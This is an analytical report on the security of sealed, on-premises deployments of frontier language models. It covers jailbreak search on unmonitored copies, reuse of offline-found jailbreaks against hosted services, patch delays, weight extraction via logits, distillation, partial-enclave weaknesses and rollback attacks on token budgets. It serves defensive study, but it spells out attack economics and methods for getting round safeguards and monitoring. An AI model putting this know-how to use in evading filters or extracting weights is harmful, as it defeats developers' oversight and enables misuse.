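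These times measure an expert's own work, so they mostly reflect the model and its filters. They also depend heavily on the subject and the developer. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were much easier to discover outside biology, and some recent models could still be jailbroken with basic, widely known methods. A model's general ability hardly predicted its resistance. The developer's effort on safeguards seemed to matter much more, so a buyer could not assume that a capable sealed model is well guarded.

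The seven-hour figure is a better guide than the bounty results to how long a disconnected copy would last, because it comes from experts who built a new attack. If it had all the same filters, a copy of that system would have kept such experts out for about a working day, which is a short time for a government or a criminal group.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older NVIDIA GPU, to search for universal jailbreaks (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). An H200 is rated at about three times the speed of an A100, so a sealed server with eight H200s would need about three years to do as much. The holder of one machine cannot match the developer's search, and the developer can include any resulting fixes in the sealed copy.

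The best jailbreak OpenAI found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time at first and never after OpenAI patched them, though OpenAI's result after the patch covers only this one attack.

AISI then tested the same system over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI patched the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. AISI had advantages that real attackers lack, including knowing the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, seeing the reasoning of its safety monitor, and learning immediately how the filters had labelled each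 attempt.

GPT-5.6's final state therefore depends heavily on patching. A sealed copy made on launch day would include only the fixes made up to that day. It would probably be vulnerable to other universal jailbreaks that experts with inside knowledge could find within hours. Outsiders would take longer, but these tests do not show how much longer.

Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic wrote at launch that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic could not detect or stop them at a disconnected site, because it would never see the attempts or the use.

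Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to help it catch new attacks. To sell a disconnected copy, Anthropic would have to change this policy or have the recipient keep the logs and hand them over.

Refusal training is improving, which matters more for sealed copies than for hosted ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. But in the simple model, cutting the success rate from 41 percent to 8.5 percent only makes the search about five times longer. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers high-risk more strictly, but this requires knowing what each account has been doing, which it can't know for a sealed copy run without monitoring.

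Few of these results test only the safeguards that a disconnected copy would keep. OpenAI did switch off some of its safeguards and enforcement for an earlier AISI test of its protections against biological misuse, so that the testers could attack parts of the system separately. A developer that planned to ship a sealed model could commission the same kind of test with every safeguard that depends on hosting turned off, and publish how long the remaining ones took to break.

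### Long tasks and second chances

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that unlock only one request. Serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, "the cost to the attacker increases exponentially."

That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose each turn takes 1,000 attempts on average and the task has 100 turns. An attacker who can retry from the last successful turn needs about 100,000 attempts, because the attempts for each turn add instead of multiplying. The assumed server could answer those in about 83 minutes. On a hosted service, the same 100,000 attempts would use up 5,000 accounts at 20 flags each.

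Bans therefore make narrow jailbreaks hard to use, and without them the difference between a narrow and a universal jailbreak shrinks. OpenAI explicitly relies on bans in its reasoning about biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps, and counts on frequent refusals or bans to slow them down.

Anthropic has tested something close to this by giving an automated attacker up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and letting it go back and start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted better than its earlier generally available models and that nobody had yet jailbroken its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. It also warns that most of the test tasks were simple. The 400-turn limit is small compared with the millions of turns possible on a sealed server.

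### Taking a local jailbreak to the hosted service

Someone who finds a jailbreak on a sealed copy may want to use it on the hosted version, which is likely to be faster, better connected and perhaps newer. If both run the same weights, the model should respond in much the same way to the same input, so whether the jailbreak works depends mainly on the filters around the hosted version.

Developers already sell one model with different filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and Anthropic supplies it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An input that gets past the refusal training in one should usually work on the other, but on Fable a separate program may detect the request and send it to a weaker model.

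Sharma's replayed attempts give a rough estimate of how much this helps. About 3.6 percent of the attempts that got past safety training alone (0.5 in every 14) also got past both filters. At that rate, someone with a supply of different local jailbreaks would have to try about 19 on the hosted service for an even chance that one works. In the earlier example, a single account's allowance would cover those attempts, while searching directly on the hosted service would have used up the allowances of 3,500 accounts.

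The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The testers in that study designed their attempts to get past the filters, while someone searching on an unfiltered copy can't tell what the filters would catch. Newer filters are also better. And the 19 jailbreaks would have to use different ideas, since variations on one idea might all fail together. But the estimate shows how a private search could turn a long and visible campaign into a handful of requests.

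If the sealed copy contains the same filters as the hosted service, the estimate changes completely, because whatever gets past them locally should also get past them on the hosted service until the developer changes something. The filters make the sealed copy harder to misuse, but they also let its holder practise privately for attacks on the hosted service. AISI's rapid success against GPT-5.6 suggests how useful that practice can be, particularly if the sealed system shows which filter blocked an attempt or how close it came to succeeding. A developer could avoid the problem by giving sealed copies different filters, but would then have to build and test two sets.

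The developer of a hosted model may still notice a jailbreak that was found offline, because its first use on the hosted model appears in the developer's logs, even if the thousands of failures before it do not. The developer can then patch the flaw. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds, so old jailbreaks tend to become less useful. These defenses work only against jailbreaks the developer knows about, and a careful attacker might save a good one for a single important use.

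Other sealed copies are an easier target. A jailbreak found at one site should work on every site with the same model and filters, because they all lack the hosted layers. An insider at a bank, for example, could then get a jailbreak from someone who had already found one instead of searching for it.

### How long a disconnected copy stays unpatched

The time that a known jailbreak keeps working at a site is the sum of three delays:

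exposure = time until the developer learns of it + time to build a fix + time until the site installs it

The history of Fable 5 gives an idea of the middle one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it restored access the next day.

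The severity of that flaw is disputed. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Whatever the flaw's severity, the developer was able to withdraw the model from every user within a day and return it with a new filter less than three weeks later, but neither step would have reached a disconnected copy.

At an air-gapped site that follows Google's contract and installs each release within 30 days, an 18-day fix like this one would take up to 48 days to arrive. At a site where updates come only with replacement hardware, the fix would arrive with the next machine. A Google Cloud Dedicated partner could in principle run without a connection for up to 12 months. A recipient that has found a jailbreak and wants to keep it would not install the fix.

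A copy that misses its updates also becomes easier to jailbreak as knowledge of its vulnerabilities spreads. An AISI expert broke one system in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. A disconnected copy offers no protection against a flaw like that, because the attacker does not have to search for it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks indirectly supports the same point. It scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic may raise the rating where no fix is likely soon. By that logic, a jailbreak of a disconnected copy should generally rate higher than the same jailbreak of a hosted model. The scale also gives a lower score to techniques that need many retries. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but it understates the severity when a local machine can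 process 20 attempts a second.

Honest customers have a reason to install updates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that changes to the filters had cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. A hospital with a copy from June would still be running the stricter filters and losing answers to ordinary medical questions. Developers could encourage updating by putting new protections and relaxed restrictions in the same update.

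### Recipients who search in order to report

The lack of monitoring helps testers as well as attackers. An honest recipient can test a sealed model hard without losing its account, and can use confidential material that it would never send to the developer. An army, for example, could check whether the model reveals information that only the army knows is dangerous.

Local testing can also find faults that exist nowhere else. During Anthropic's bounty for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter was working, but a mistake in how Anthropic had connected it to the model let through up to 128 more tokens after it flagged the answer. A sealed server runs its own version of the software that connects the two, so it may have similar faults that testing the hosted service would not reveal.

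Developers already depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has a programme where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, and OpenAI keeps a response team on duty around the clock. Neither was designed for customers whose machines are offline. Someone at an offline site would have to write the finding down, get permission to take it out, and send it from another computer.

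Some recipients might prefer not to disclose a jailbreak they find. A military or intelligence agency that found one in a widely used model might see it as a weapon. US policy on ordinary software flaws, which Anthropic cites approvingly, is that disclosure is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", so the government can still keep some flaws secret.

Reports from honest sites protect the hosted service and every site that installs the resulting fix, but a hostile recipient's copy will stay vulnerable to the old jailbreak for as long as the machine runs. Still, the reports cost the developer little. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the thousands of hours of testing in Sharma's study, which is probably less than the price of one eight-GPU server, so a developer could afford to offer every sealed customer the same terms.

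## Whether queries can reveal the weights, and what hiding them still prevents

Distilling a sealed model or finding a jailbreak for it does not give the recipient its weights. Parameter extraction is the attempt to work out the weights from the model's answers. If it succeeded, the seal would be worthless, because the recipient would have the same file a thief would have taken from the developer.

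Copying a model's behaviour is a looser goal than recovering its weights. A student may have a tenth as many weights as its teacher, and it mostly learns the skills that its training data cover. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) points out that two models that answer alike can have very different weights. Someone who recovered the weights would get all of the model's skills, including ones they never thought to ask about, and could then retrain it.

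### What full lists of scores give away

In the best-known work on extracting language model weights, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models through the ordinary paid interface. Their method, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, relies on logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token.

A language model's last step is a multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, the internal vector, and the last layer multiplies it by a grid of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

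logits = W × internal vector

The internal vector is much shorter than the list of logits, so the logits cannot vary freely. In the LLaMA models, the vector's length h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose, in the earlier example about the capital of Australia, that the internal vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the last layer computes 2a for Canberra, a + b for Sydney and 2b for Melbourne. The logits 4, 2 and 0 come from a = 2 and b = 0. Another prompt might give a = 1 and b = 3, which produces the logits 2, 4 and 6. Every later list is a combination of these two. For instance, a = 0 and b = 1 produces 0, 1 and 2, which is a third of the second list minus a sixth of the first. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore tell that the internal vector has two numbers.

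With a real model, the attacker collects lists from random prompts until every new list is a mixture of earlier ones. The number collected before that point is h. Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 lists for Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose h is 2,048. Their estimates were within one of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

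An attacker can recover W from the same lists, but only up to a change of coordinates. The attacker cannot tell whether the model internally uses a and b or, say, their sum and difference, because a suitably altered W would give the same logits.

Commercial interfaces did not return full lists. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. They also showed that an attacker can do without the probabilities by raising one token's bias until the model picks it. The bias needed is the gap between that token's logit and the logit of the token the model would otherwise pick. In the example, Sydney would overtake Canberra at a bias of just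 over 2.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) worked out what it would take to remove some of the ambiguity. Nearly all language models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every list of logits lies on it. The exact shape of the ellipse can be used to work out how W stretches the sphere, which roughly halves the number of remaining unknowns.

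The table combines the two sets of costs, at the prices hosted customers paid when each paper appeared.

| Model | Size of internal vector | Finding that size | Recovering W up to a change of coordinates | Collecting enough answers to fit the ellipse (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | About $1,000 |
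| OpenAI gpt-3.5-turbo | Not published | $200 to $800 | $2,000 to $8,000 (estimate) | About $150,000 |
| A 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | | | About $16.5 million |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiments and confirmed that the sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues recovered all of W only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues reported that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers any token probabilities, and only for a few models.

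On a sealed server with an interface like the one OpenAI used to have, the prices would not matter. The attack is estimated to need fewer than 400 million queries for gpt-3.5-turbo, and the server assumed earlier could answer that many in about 11 hours at one token each. A developer hosting the model could notice hundreds of millions of single-token queries, but nobody would be watching at a disconnected site. The attack's success there depends on whether the developer lets the sealed software return probabilities or accept biases.

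Fitting the ellipse would still be out of reach, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the length of the model's internal vector. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, the attacker needs about 34 million full lists of logits. A sealed server could supply them in under an hour if it returned a full list with every token, or in about 80 days if it returned five probabilities at a time. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse for a model with one million weights, and they extrapolated that a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that this figure is only a rough guide, and a better algorithm could change it.

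The last layer is also a small part of the model. For the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, W has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4 percent). They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer.

### Beyond the last layer

Researchers have recovered whole networks from the networks' outputs, but only small ones of an older kind. They look for inputs at which one of the network's internal units switches on or off, then work out that unit's weights from how the output changes there. The largest network recovered this way that is mentioned in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) had 1.2 million weights. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), these attacks typically need a network that calculates with 64-bit numbers, while language models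 usually use 16 bits or fewer.

Language models' weights are also harder to recover because the older method changes an input by a tiny amount and measures the effect, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than the last layer.

Two papers from August 2026 get further by assuming more access. Shi and Fu recovered working equivalents of single feed-forward blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. These blocks are components inside each layer that hold a large fraction of a model's weights. The median error was below 1 percent when the block ran in high precision. In the four tests with number formats closer to ordinary use, the median error was between 0.3 and 4.6 percent, and no recovered block matched the stored weights exactly.

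Hasan and Vassilev, at the US standards institute NIST, did something similar with small image-recognition models. They sent 8,193 queries to one block and closely recovered most of the directions of its internal weights. With their substitute block in place, the model gave the same top answer as the original more than 92 percent of the time.

In both papers, the attacker sends chosen numbers straight into a block and reads the numbers that come out. The user of a sealed language model can do neither, since they can only enter tokens and read the tokens that come out, with dozens of layers in between. Shi and Fu write that getting a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies how to recover the weights of attention, the other main component of each layer, but in a simplified setting that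 it describes as having no immediate implications.

The seal therefore looks safe against parameter extraction for now. This assurance is weaker than the one encryption gives, because it rests on nobody having found a method. A developer could reasonably worry that someone might find one during the years a sealed machine stays in service, since the developer cannot patch a disconnected machine.

### How much information text can carry

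If the interface returns only text, there is a limit that no cleverness can get around. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits of information. For a vocabulary of 100,000 this is 16.6 bits, or about 2 bytes. The time needed to get a model's weights out is therefore at least:

days = model size in bits / (tokens per day × log₂ V)

The assumed server writes 864 million tokens a day, which can carry at most 1.8 gigabytes. Copying out a one-terabyte model (about 500 billion weights at two bytes each) through those tokens would take over 550 days, or at least 111 days at 50,000 tokens a second. Ten servers would cut either figure to a tenth.

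*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same limit to a more dangerous attacker, who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in its replies. That attacker decides what each token encodes, so they could come fairly close to the limit. The recipient of a sealed model cannot do this while the seal holds, because altered software would fail attestation.

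A recipient who only asks questions would get much less than 16.6 bits from each token, because most tokens in a reply are easy to predict and carry almost no new information. If each token carried 2 bits, a figure assumed for illustration, the 550 days would become more than 12 years. Even then, the recipient would have the right number of bits about the weights but would still need a way to solve for the weights from them.

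The limit can overstate the developer's protection if the sealed model is a lightly retrained version of a public one, because the recipient already has most of the information and needs only the difference.

It also gives no reassurance about an interface that returns full logits. Each list of logits reflects an internal vector of perhaps 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A terabyte would therefore take 61 million lists, which the assumed server could produce in under two hours. The weights would then be protected only because nobody knows how to work them out from the lists.

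The limit does not restrict distillation, because a student does not need the teacher's weights. The 800,000 reasoning traces in the earlier example come to 4 billion tokens, which carry at most 8.3 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of a one-terabyte teacher. They can still teach a student a good deal, because it starts as an open model that already has the language, most of the facts and much of the reasoning. Kaunismaa and colleagues made open models better at hazardous science with a training set of under 10 million tokens, or at most 21 megabytes. A developer could therefore lose much of what makes its weights valuable even if it proved that they had not leaked through the answers.

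### Designs that leave part of the model outside the enclave

Everything so far assumes that the whole model stays inside the enclave, but some designs hide only part of it. One reason is speed, because enclaves on ordinary processors are slow and have little protected memory. This is a serious problem for phones and other devices without a GPU that can seal itself. The other reason is customisation, since a customer can retrain the layers left open.

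Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested how well such designs resist distillation. They used five open models with between 1.3 and 70 billion weights and treated some layers as secret. The attacker knew the design of the hidden layers, could use the open ones freely, and could see what the hidden part passed to the rest. The attacker replaced the hidden layers with new ones and trained these on about 51,000 of the original model's answers.

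Their measure is the distillation ratio:

distillation ratio = replica's score / original model's score

A ratio of 100 percent means the replica does as well as the original. The table gives the average over 16 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, coding and mathematics, for four of the models. SOLID, the design Huang and colleagues propose, hides a few of the first layers.

| Model | Only the last layer hidden | SOLID | Whole model hidden |
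|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding only the last layer clearly fails. With 500,000 answers instead of 51,000, the ratio for that design reached 96.9 percent. Hiding the first few layers seems to work as well as hiding everything, even though they hold at most 6.25 percent of the weights. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors in an early layer passing through all the later ones and ruining the result.

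The last column is a misleading measure of what a full seal achieves. With every layer hidden, the attacker in this experiment starts from random values and tries to train an entire language model on 51,000 answers, which is hopeless. The replicas scored almost nothing in coding and mathematics. Most of the 22 to 26 percent probably comes from guessing on multiple-choice tests. On PIQA, which offers two answers per question, the replica of Llama2-70B reached 63 percent of the original's score, about what guessing would give.

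A real distiller would start from the best open model available, as all the serious ones described earlier did. The experiment therefore shows that a full seal leaves the attacker no head start from the sealed model's own layers, but not how good a student could become. The same doubt applies to SOLID. An attacker might replace the hidden layers with the first layers of a related open model instead of random values, and Huang and colleagues do not report trying this.

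Other designs run the heavy arithmetic on an unprotected GPU but scramble the weights first. The enclave keeps the key and unscrambles the results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published schemes leave too much of the weights' structure intact because they shuffle and rescale the weights or add limited noise. When the secret model was a retrained public one, they could use the public version as a guide to build a close substitute. Their improved scheme reduced the substitute's quality, on average, to what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. They tested it on only four small models and do not claim that it is secure in general.

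Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, recovered exact weights without needing a public relative of the model. To save time, the designs they studied reuse a small stock of secret random numbers, and an observer who collects enough of the traffic can work out the secrets. Recovering one layer took about six minutes for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and under two hours for a 405-billion-weight model. Their copy of the smaller model scored exactly the same as the original on a mathematics test. They estimate that using fresh random numbers each time would fix the problem but make the system 37 to 55 times slower.

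Both attacks work even against a perfect enclave, because they use only what leaves it. They do not apply to a model that stays entirely inside the enclaves of confidential GPUs, which Zhou and colleagues explicitly leave out of their study. The case for sealing only part of a model on a server is also weak. Huang and colleagues justify their partial design partly by the prohibitive overhead of sealing a large model completely, but the 4 to 8 percent slowdown that Chrapek and colleagues measured suggests that the overhead is now small, at least for a model that fits on one GPU. A buyer or regulator who is told that a model is sealed should therefore ask whether that covers the whole model.

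### What the holder of the machine can measure

A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers and how long they take, but the recipient of a sealed server can also attach instruments to it. Timing, power use and traffic between the processor and memory can all reveal information about the computation. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports that power measurements can recover some of a neural network's weights, though this is harder than recovering a cipher's key the same way.

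Less is known about large language models. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, notes that generating text one token at a time produces a regular pattern of memory accesses, which may be visible from outside an enclave. According to the survey, nobody has systematically studied such leaks from language models in enclaves. Many of the security results above, including those of Saini and colleagues, assume that the enclave has no such leaks.

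### What hidden weights still prevent

As long as the seal holds, the recipient cannot do several things that anyone with open weights can. The closest substitutes through the interface vary a lot in quality.

Someone with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing. Kaunismaa and colleagues used open models that other people had already retrained this way. Someone with a sealed model has to find a jailbreak instead, which may make the model less capable and may stop working after an update.

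This protection disappears if the customer can retrain part of the model. SOLID leaves most layers open for that purpose, and customers could adapt it nearly as well as a fully open model. Huang and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves. A customer who can improve a model's alignment can presumably also undo it, so a design like SOLID may protect the developer's property while giving up much of the protection against misuse.

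**Gradients and internal activations.** A gradient shows how a small change anywhere in the calculation would alter the output. An attacker can use it to work out, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely. Activations are the numbers passing between layers, which an attacker can read or change as the model runs. Zhou and colleagues list both among the things that a model on an unprotected device exposes and a hosted interface never would. The feed-forward results depended on such access. Shi and Fu could feed chosen numbers into blocks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma because those models are open, and nobody can yet do the equivalent through the final outputs of a sealed model.

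A recipient may get some of this benefit indirectly. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can study a replica's internals, find its weaknesses, and use them against related models. A student distilled from the sealed model might serve as such a replica, although its weaknesses will not always match the teacher's.

The recipient of a sealed model can run it only on approved machines. In the experiment by Saini and colleagues, the shielded Llama model generated 18 tokens a second, while the stolen copy generated 240 on the same kind of GPU without the enclave. The gain would be much smaller against a fully sealed server, which loses little speed. More importantly, someone with the weights could rent a thousand GPUs for a week. The recipient of a sealed model has to buy each machine from the developer or its partner, who may be suspicious if a bank orders fifty.

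When Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, it gave everyone the same model it had. A dishonest recipient of a sealed model can publish only what they produce by querying it, such as a collection of answers, a jailbreak or a student model trained on those answers. A jailbreak is useful only to people with access to the same model. Anyone can use a student, but it is usually weaker than its teacher, as in the software-repair tests by Ahmad and colleagues.

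**Use after expiry.** Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users within a day, but Zhipu could not have done the same with GLM-5.3, because other people hold copies of it. Customers also hold copies of a sealed model, but if it needs regular permission to run, the developer can stop it by withholding that permission. At a permanently disconnected site, the model may never expire unless the developer builds in a limit.

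### Two views of what hiding the weights is worth

*On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* argues that running closed models on customers' own machines protects their data and reduces misuse compared with releasing open weights, provided the developer prevents theft of the model. This comparison is sound, because a person who can only send prompts has fewer ways to misuse a model than one who can also retrain it, copy it and give it away.

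The paper is less persuasive as an argument for sealed machines over hosted ones. A hosted model's weights are also hidden, and its developer can see the queries. Moving the model to the customer's building protects the weights no better and removes that monitoring. The paper's solution, which seals only a few layers, also gives up some of the control over retraining that made sealed deployment safer than open weights.

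The opposite view is that hiding the weights achieves little because a model's outputs are enough to imitate it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) concludes from a decade of research that someone who can query a model can approximate it or reconstruct part of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes how, from a developer's point of view, an interface that returns reasoning traces or token probabilities lets competitors reproduce a model's abilities without paying to develop them.

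Much depends on how close a copy the recipient needs. Some of the research behind the first claim was on small classifiers, which are far easier to copy than a language model, and researchers have reconstructed only the last layer of large models. Someone who wants a cheap model for one task may not care that the student model performs worse than its teacher. A rival developer probably would, and so might anyone attempting a long, dangerous project that one mistake would ruin.

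Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing parameters is a greater threat than the distillation that any interface already allows. On the evidence since then, distillation is the greater threat today, because it works and recovering a large model's weights from its answers does not. Hiding the weights still matters, mostly because it keeps a recipient from using the teacher's full ability without its refusals and from running the teacher anywhere, neither of which a student can reproduce. It matters less each time the best open models catch up with the sealed one, since a recipient could then get both by downloading an open model and retraining it.

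## Limits that can be built into the sealed system

Even if a recipient cannot work out the weights from a sealed model's answers, it can still use the answers. The developer can limit how many answers the recipient gets and in what form, because it writes the software that runs inside the enclave, and attestation stops the recipient from swapping in a version without the limits. A developer that ships a sealed model with no limits has therefore chosen to allow unmonitored use.

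The limits are weaker than a hosted service's defences in two ways. The software has access to only one site's requests, and at a disconnected site the developer can't adjust the software when someone finds a way around the limits.

### Speed caps and token budgets

The simplest limit is a speed cap, under which the sealed software releases at most a set number of tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are. The cap needs a clock that the recipient cannot speed up. Because it doesn't need to store any data, the recipient can't get around it by restarting the machine.

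The developer has to set the speed cap high enough for the busiest hour, which leaves capacity unused at other times. Suppose an organisation's 2,000 staff each use 200,000 output tokens a day, or 400 million in total. Use this heavy is likely only if AI agents work on their behalf. If everyone works the same eight hours, they need about 13,900 tokens a second, or two of the servers assumed earlier. A cap at that speed allows 1.2 billion tokens in 24 hours, so someone who used the other 16 hours could collect 800 million tokens a day, enough for a 4-billion-token training set in five days. A cap of 4,600 tokens a second would remove the unused capacity, but the staff would wait three times as long for their answers.

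A budget instead limits the total number of tokens. The software counts the tokens it has released and stops when they reach the allowance for the month or the contract. The table shows how far the same organisation's normal use would go towards the harvests and searches described earlier. The middle column is for a dishonest organisation that uses the whole allowance for the task. The last column is for an insider who diverts a tenth of it, which is 40 million tokens a day.

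| Task | Output tokens | Using the whole allowance | Skimming a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless science answers that teach a hazardous skill | 10 million | 36 minutes | 6 hours |
| 69,000 jailbreak attempts | 35 million | 2 hours | 21 hours |
| 800,000 reasoning traces | 4 billion | 10 days | 100 days |
| 16 million exchanges | 32 billion | 80 days | 800 days |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | 302 billion | 2 years | 21 years |

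A budget can therefore separate ordinary office work from extraction on the largest scale, but not from a jailbreak search or a small, well-chosen training set, because these use fewer tokens than a day's normal work. The 4-billion-token set falls in between. To get it, a dishonest organisation would have to give up only ten days of normal work, but an insider would have to go unnoticed for over three months.

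Budgets work better for small customers. A clinic with 50 staff at the same rate of use would have to use its whole allowance for 400 days to produce the 4 billion tokens. But this depends on the developer knowing the real number of staff, which a customer that wants to harvest answers has an incentive to exaggerate.

The period a limit covers also matters. A daily allowance of 400 million tokens goes unused at weekends and on holidays. In a year with 250 working days, that unused allowance adds up to 46 billion tokens, more than the 32 billion in the table. An annual budget based on working days would remove this unused allowance, but the system would refuse staff requests if they had an unusually busy year.

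### How a recipient could reset the count

An enclave loses its memory when the machine stops. To keep a count of the tokens it has released, it has to encrypt the count and save it on a disk that the recipient owns. The recipient cannot read or edit the file but can copy it. In a rollback attack, the recipient copies the file, uses up the token budget, and then restores the old copy. In a cloning attack, the recipient starts two copies of the enclave from the same file, and each one uses the full budget.

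The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. The enclave raises the counter whenever it saves and writes the new value into the file. When it restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter, and a mismatch means somebody has restored an old file. The enclave must also check that the counter is on the same chip as before, or the recipient could install a new chip whose counter starts at zero.

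Good counters are scarce. According to *CRISP* (2024), Intel built them into some processors with SGX, its older kind of enclave, but they were too slow and limited to be practical. The security chips found in many computers have similar problems and wear out quickly, while a type of flash memory called eMMC has counters that are faster and last longer. Confidential virtual machines, which Google uses for its connected Gemini server, have no such counter, according to *CVM-Store* (2026), so a trusted party outside the virtual machine must keep the count, either in a separate enclave nearby or on a remote service.

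The software could update the counter once per million tokens instead of after every token, so the assumed server would make 864 updates a day, or nearly a million in three years. If the software releases a million tokens and then records them, the recipient can cut the power just before each update and never use up any budget. If it records them first, the recipient loses up to a million unused tokens from its budget in each power cut.

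*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) gives the example of a customer who may receive at most 100 answers with detailed token probabilities. The model may compute a 101st such answer, but the protected software does not release it. Restoring a snapshot from when the count was 20 does not give the customer more answers, because the protected count stays at 100. If two requests arrive when one answer is left, only one can receive it. For several machines, Das suggests dividing the limit into separate shares, so that no two machines can use the same part of it.

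Das's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Das submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, defines no protocol or hardware design, and expires in March 2027. It also covers less than its title suggests, because it restricts only information richer than ordinary answers, such as probabilities and internal activations. Das acknowledges that people allowed to collect ordinary answers can still train on them.

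Anyone building the system would also have to consider patents. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), filed with the IETF, discloses a patent application of about 8,598 pages. Das offers to license any claims that an adopted IETF standard would need on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee. No patent office has granted the claims yet.

A developer with a connection to the machine can avoid most of this by keeping the count itself. Google's connected server already exports token counts and stops running without regular attestation, so a budget would be a small addition. For a disconnected site, the developer could send a signed code each month that adds to the allowance. The machine would still need a protected counter to record which codes it has already used.

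If a repair moves the model to a new machine, the old counter stays behind. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system that transfers the counter's value and stops the process if the value does not load correctly. The recipient might also reinstall an old version of the software to bring back a flaw that the developer has fixed. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) covers this attack. A protected record of the latest version number can prevent it, but only after the recipient has installed the fix.

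### Withholding the richest outputs

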